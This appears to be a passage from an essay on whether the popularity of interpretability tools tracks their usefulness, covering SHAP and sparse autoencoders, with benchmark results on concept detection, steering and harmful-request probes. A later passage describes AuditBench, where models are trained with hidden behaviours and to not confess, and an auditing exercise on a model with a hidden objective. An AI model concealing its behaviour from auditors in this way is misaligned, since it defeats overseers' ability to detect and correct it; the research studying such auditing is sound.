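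To see how this can happen, suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income alone. It gives 0.7 to someone who earns £50,000 and 0.4 to the baseline applicant, who earns £30,000. A complete method has to credit income with the whole difference, 0.3, whether the score is rising, flat or falling at £50,000. The 0.3 therefore can't be used to tell whether a small raise would help the applicant. Anyone with access to the model could find out by entering £51,000. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that, once the user has defined the task, running the model repeatedly can outperform many complex attribution methods.

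SHAP still has uses despite the theorems. In the example, 0.3 correctly measures how far income moved the score from the baseline, but it becomes misleading when someone uses it to answer a different question.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a newer test of methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering a model's output towards them. It measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random passage that contains the concept than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.426, and a simpler gradient method averaged 0.246. Reversing the simpler method's judgements would raise its score to 0.754, so they do carry information about the concept. Its low score may therefore reflect how the method fitted this task more than how well attribution works in general. However, simple alternatives scored above 0.9.

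SHAP's star count does not reflect any of this, because people who had already starred the repository when the theorems appeared had no particular reason to remove their stars.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of concepts. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder gives each feature a fixed direction, multiplies the direction by the feature's value and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. In a common version, training minimises

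(squared reconstruction error) + *λ* × (sum of the feature values),

where *λ* controls how strongly training favours short lists.

Suppose a model's activations at one word are two numbers, (2.7, 1.0), and the SAE has four features. The encoder sets feature A to 2, feature C to 1 and the others to zero. If A's direction is (1, 0) and C's is (0.6, 0.8), the decoder produces 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. With *λ* at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so the total to minimise is 0.35. A real SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, can have 73,728 features for 2,304 activations.

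The features come without names. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers usually label a feature by showing another language model some texts on which the feature has a high value and some on which it has a low one, and asking what the first group has in common. Early labels included "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". Researchers can also raise a feature's value while the model runs. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and produced a chatbot that kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

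SAEs became popular partly because nobody has to list the concepts in advance. But nobody knows the true list of concepts for a real language model, so researchers couldn't check SAEs against it. For some time, they mostly judged SAEs by how well they rebuilt the activations from few features. In 2025, several teams tested SAEs on practical tasks instead.

### Three tests on practical jobs

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. These included requests hidden inside jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The team had a stake in SAEs because it had released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of them. It compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

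The team expected the linear probe to do well on familiar data but thought SAEs might have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns. To test this, they trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the probes hadn't seen. The linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes with five or more SAE features came close to perfect on familiar data but transferred less well than the linear probe.

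The original SAEs for the chat model had not been trained on its replies, which could have made the test unfair, so the team trained them further on chat data. That improved the results but didn't close the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. A probe trained on activations rebuilt by the original SAEs scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar examples than one trained on the real activations, compared with about 0.002 lower on familiar test data.

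Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the same idea on 113 datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball. To simulate a practitioner's choice, they picked whichever of five ordinary classification methods did best on validation data and applied it to new test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs were useful, adding the probes should have raised the average test score.

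In ordinary conditions, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score would have fallen slightly. An extra option can lower the score because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples or making one class rare, but SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement. In separate comparisons with mislabelled training data or altered test data, the SAE probes did no better on average than logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

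The researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform simpler methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admit that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". Those results disappeared whenever they worked hard on a simple alternative, but a less persistent team could easily have published them.

**Detection and steering.** AxBench covers 500 concepts for each of four positions in two Gemma models. A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which gives low ratings more weight than an ordinary average does. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero.

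| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: train a small set of extra weights | | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means: subtract the average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature whose published label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

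The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so an SAE had supposedly found each one. The rise in detection from 0.695 to 0.917 suggests that many labels were wrong or that another feature matched the concept better. Even then, SAEs barely beat counting words, and choosing a better detector didn't improve steering.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues applied much the same idea to SAEs as Adebayo and colleagues had to saliency maps. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at or near random values and looked at how much worse these performed than fully trained ones. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point.

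| Measure | Normal SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a specific fact in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results weaken such scores as evidence that an SAE found a model's real concepts, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing. When directions only had to stay close to their starting points, each could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, and the encoder trained normally. Even a little freedom in each of tens of thousands of features probably lets an SAE learn a lot. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that the usual measures aren't enough to establish that the features are meaningful.

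Because the true features behind a model's activations are normally unknown, they also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE had a reconstruction score of about 0.71, even though one type had recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. The three weaker types included the one that Gemma Scope uses and Matryoshka SAEs, which Smith and colleagues had called an optimistic sign because they reduced some known faults.

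*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason to distrust such scores. In one set of results, a tenfold increase in the training budget raised the concept-detection score only from 0.719 to 0.730. According to the paper's subtitle, similar behaviour doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder's features are reproducible.

### The case for SAEs

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. A researcher who wants to detect a known concept can collect examples of it and train a classifier, which is a strong alternative to an SAE. SAEs should do better when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. One example is a study that used SAEs to find which concepts in a headline predict how many people engage with it. Another, from Anthropic, traced what a model represents while it adds numbers or finishes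 a poem.

Google DeepMind's own project had a small success of this kind. One of the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The team found in the data that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They removed this and other formatting differences, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar flaws in datasets, but then found them with simple probes as well.

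Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-request test didn't measure what Smith and colleagues said it did. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar data. He would consider it fairer to have a person use the features' meanings to decide which ones the classifier could rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar test, with a language model in place of the person. For a task about the phrase "living room", the model ranked a feature for living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top feature raised the score on altered data by 0.024, and the same approach raised it by 0.052 on another task. These gains are small and come from selected tasks, but they are in the direction Marks would expect.

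Marks also thinks SAEs may be most useful for removing an unwanted influence when nobody has data that isolates it. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without labelled examples of gender. Simply deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so he accepts that the task was easier than he had thought. He still believes the method could help where no such shortcut exists.

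**Better labels.** Wu and colleagues had suggested that bad labels might explain part of the poor performance of SAEs on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post by topic, and looked for SAE features that were active in posts with a particular tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and used those features to steer the model. On several forums, the results were about as good as the LoRA score from AxBench, but still behind prompting.

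Lakatos would have called this revision progressive, since blaming the labels led to a prediction that came true. But the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen reused the old LoRA score, which came from different concepts, and didn't run LoRA on the new ones. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that they were easier. The method needs a labelled dataset, so it loses part of the original appeal of SAEs. The study shows that carefully chosen features can steer a model well, but it doesn't show that most features can.

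**Hidden behaviours.** Peng and colleagues list auditing and safety among the promising uses of SAEs. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come close to testing that claim in *AuditBench*, although they designed it to compare auditing tools in general. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator that didn't know the answer in advance then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

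The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to generate many varied opening texts for the suspect model to continue, and needed no access to the suspect model's activations. SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model tested.

An SAE might have done better with a more skilled investigator. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it saw only the strongest features from 50 generic prompts at one layer. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents sometimes ignored a useful tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from its output. The result is therefore only moderate evidence against the claim that SAEs are especially good at finding unknowns.

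Evidence from human auditors is more encouraging but less conclusive. Smith and colleagues mention auditing as one of a few promising uses for SAEs. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing exercise on a model with a hidden objective. Marks, who worked on the exercise, later said that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had been a good alternative to SAEs there. He took this as a sign that people can learn more from training data than he had expected, without looking inside the model.

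### Whether popular tools expose their own failures

A defender of usage counts could accept all these results and still argue that the tools helped. Shared tools make it easier for newcomers to enter a field and check one another's results, so if a popular method doesn't work, somebody will find out. On this view, the negative results are progress, and the people who built and shared SAEs deserve some of the credit.

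The history of SAEs supports much of this argument. All three teams that ran the 2025 tests used Gemma Scope, so none of them had to train a complete set of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen, two researchers at a Danish university, used it to challenge AxBench, whose code and data are also public. They could run their experiment on some forums with a single consumer graphics card. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs with an open-source library, and each took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. If every SAE had stayed inside the company that trained it, outsiders would have had much more trouble finding these problems.

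But the decision to share the tools deserves most of the credit, and the number of people who used them much less. A few careful teams did the decisive work, and their downloads would have added very little to any count. Korznikov and colleagues used the dictionary-learning library, which had far fewer PyPI downloads than SAELens in the earlier comparison.

Popularity probably helped indirectly, by giving researchers a reason to test the tools. Few people would spend months running a 113-dataset test of a method that nobody uses, and a negative result about an obscure tool would attract little interest. Smith and colleagues say they ran their test because they and much of the field had invested so heavily in SAEs. However, a tool's popularity isn't evidence of how the test will turn out.

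Testing was also slow. The papers that started the enthusiasm for SAEs appeared in 2023, and in early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier negative results on practical tasks. Meanwhile, researchers published new types of SAE, larger SAEs and better reconstruction scores. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably somewhat over-invested in the method. Researchers could have learned this after far fewer downloads if they had compared SAEs with simple alternatives earlier.

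A flaw in Gemma Scope would have affected all three teams, just as a flaw in a shared evaluation framework would. For one of the two models in AxBench, Wu and colleagues used SAEs made for a version without chat training, because no others were available. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the risk of a shared flaw by repeating their main results with SAEs for a different model, Llama 3.1. This supports the general conclusion more than another ten teams using Gemma Scope would.

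People who use a tool also don't necessarily hear about its published failures. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) appeared months after Korznikov and colleagues' results, but its background section still describes SAE features as "highly monosemantic", meaning that each stands for a single concept. The detectors may work well even if that description is wrong.

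### Progress that public counts would miss

Some of the most influential work on SAEs happened inside companies. Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. The weights of both models are private, so outsiders couldn't have repeated either study on the same model with any library. TransformerLens uses PyTorch, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes its software in JAX, a different system for numerical computing, and has described developing its own solutions to the problems this raises. Somebody who followed only the stars and downloads of public interpretability libraries would probably have seen no sign of the work on Gemma Scope before its release.

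The same is true of Google DeepMind's decision to make SAEs a lower priority. This was one of the most informative events in the method's history, and the team behind it had little need to install anyone else's package.

Usage counts also poorly reflect the use of the methods that won. Difference-in-means takes a few lines of code and prompting takes none, so neither needs a package that people could star or download. A linear probe can come from scikit-learn, but that library is downloaded so often that a few thousand extra installations by safety researchers would not be noticeable. An SAE is complicated enough to need its own library, so its use is much easier to count. If researchers responded sensibly to these tests and switched to a simpler method, the public counts for interpretability tools would go down.
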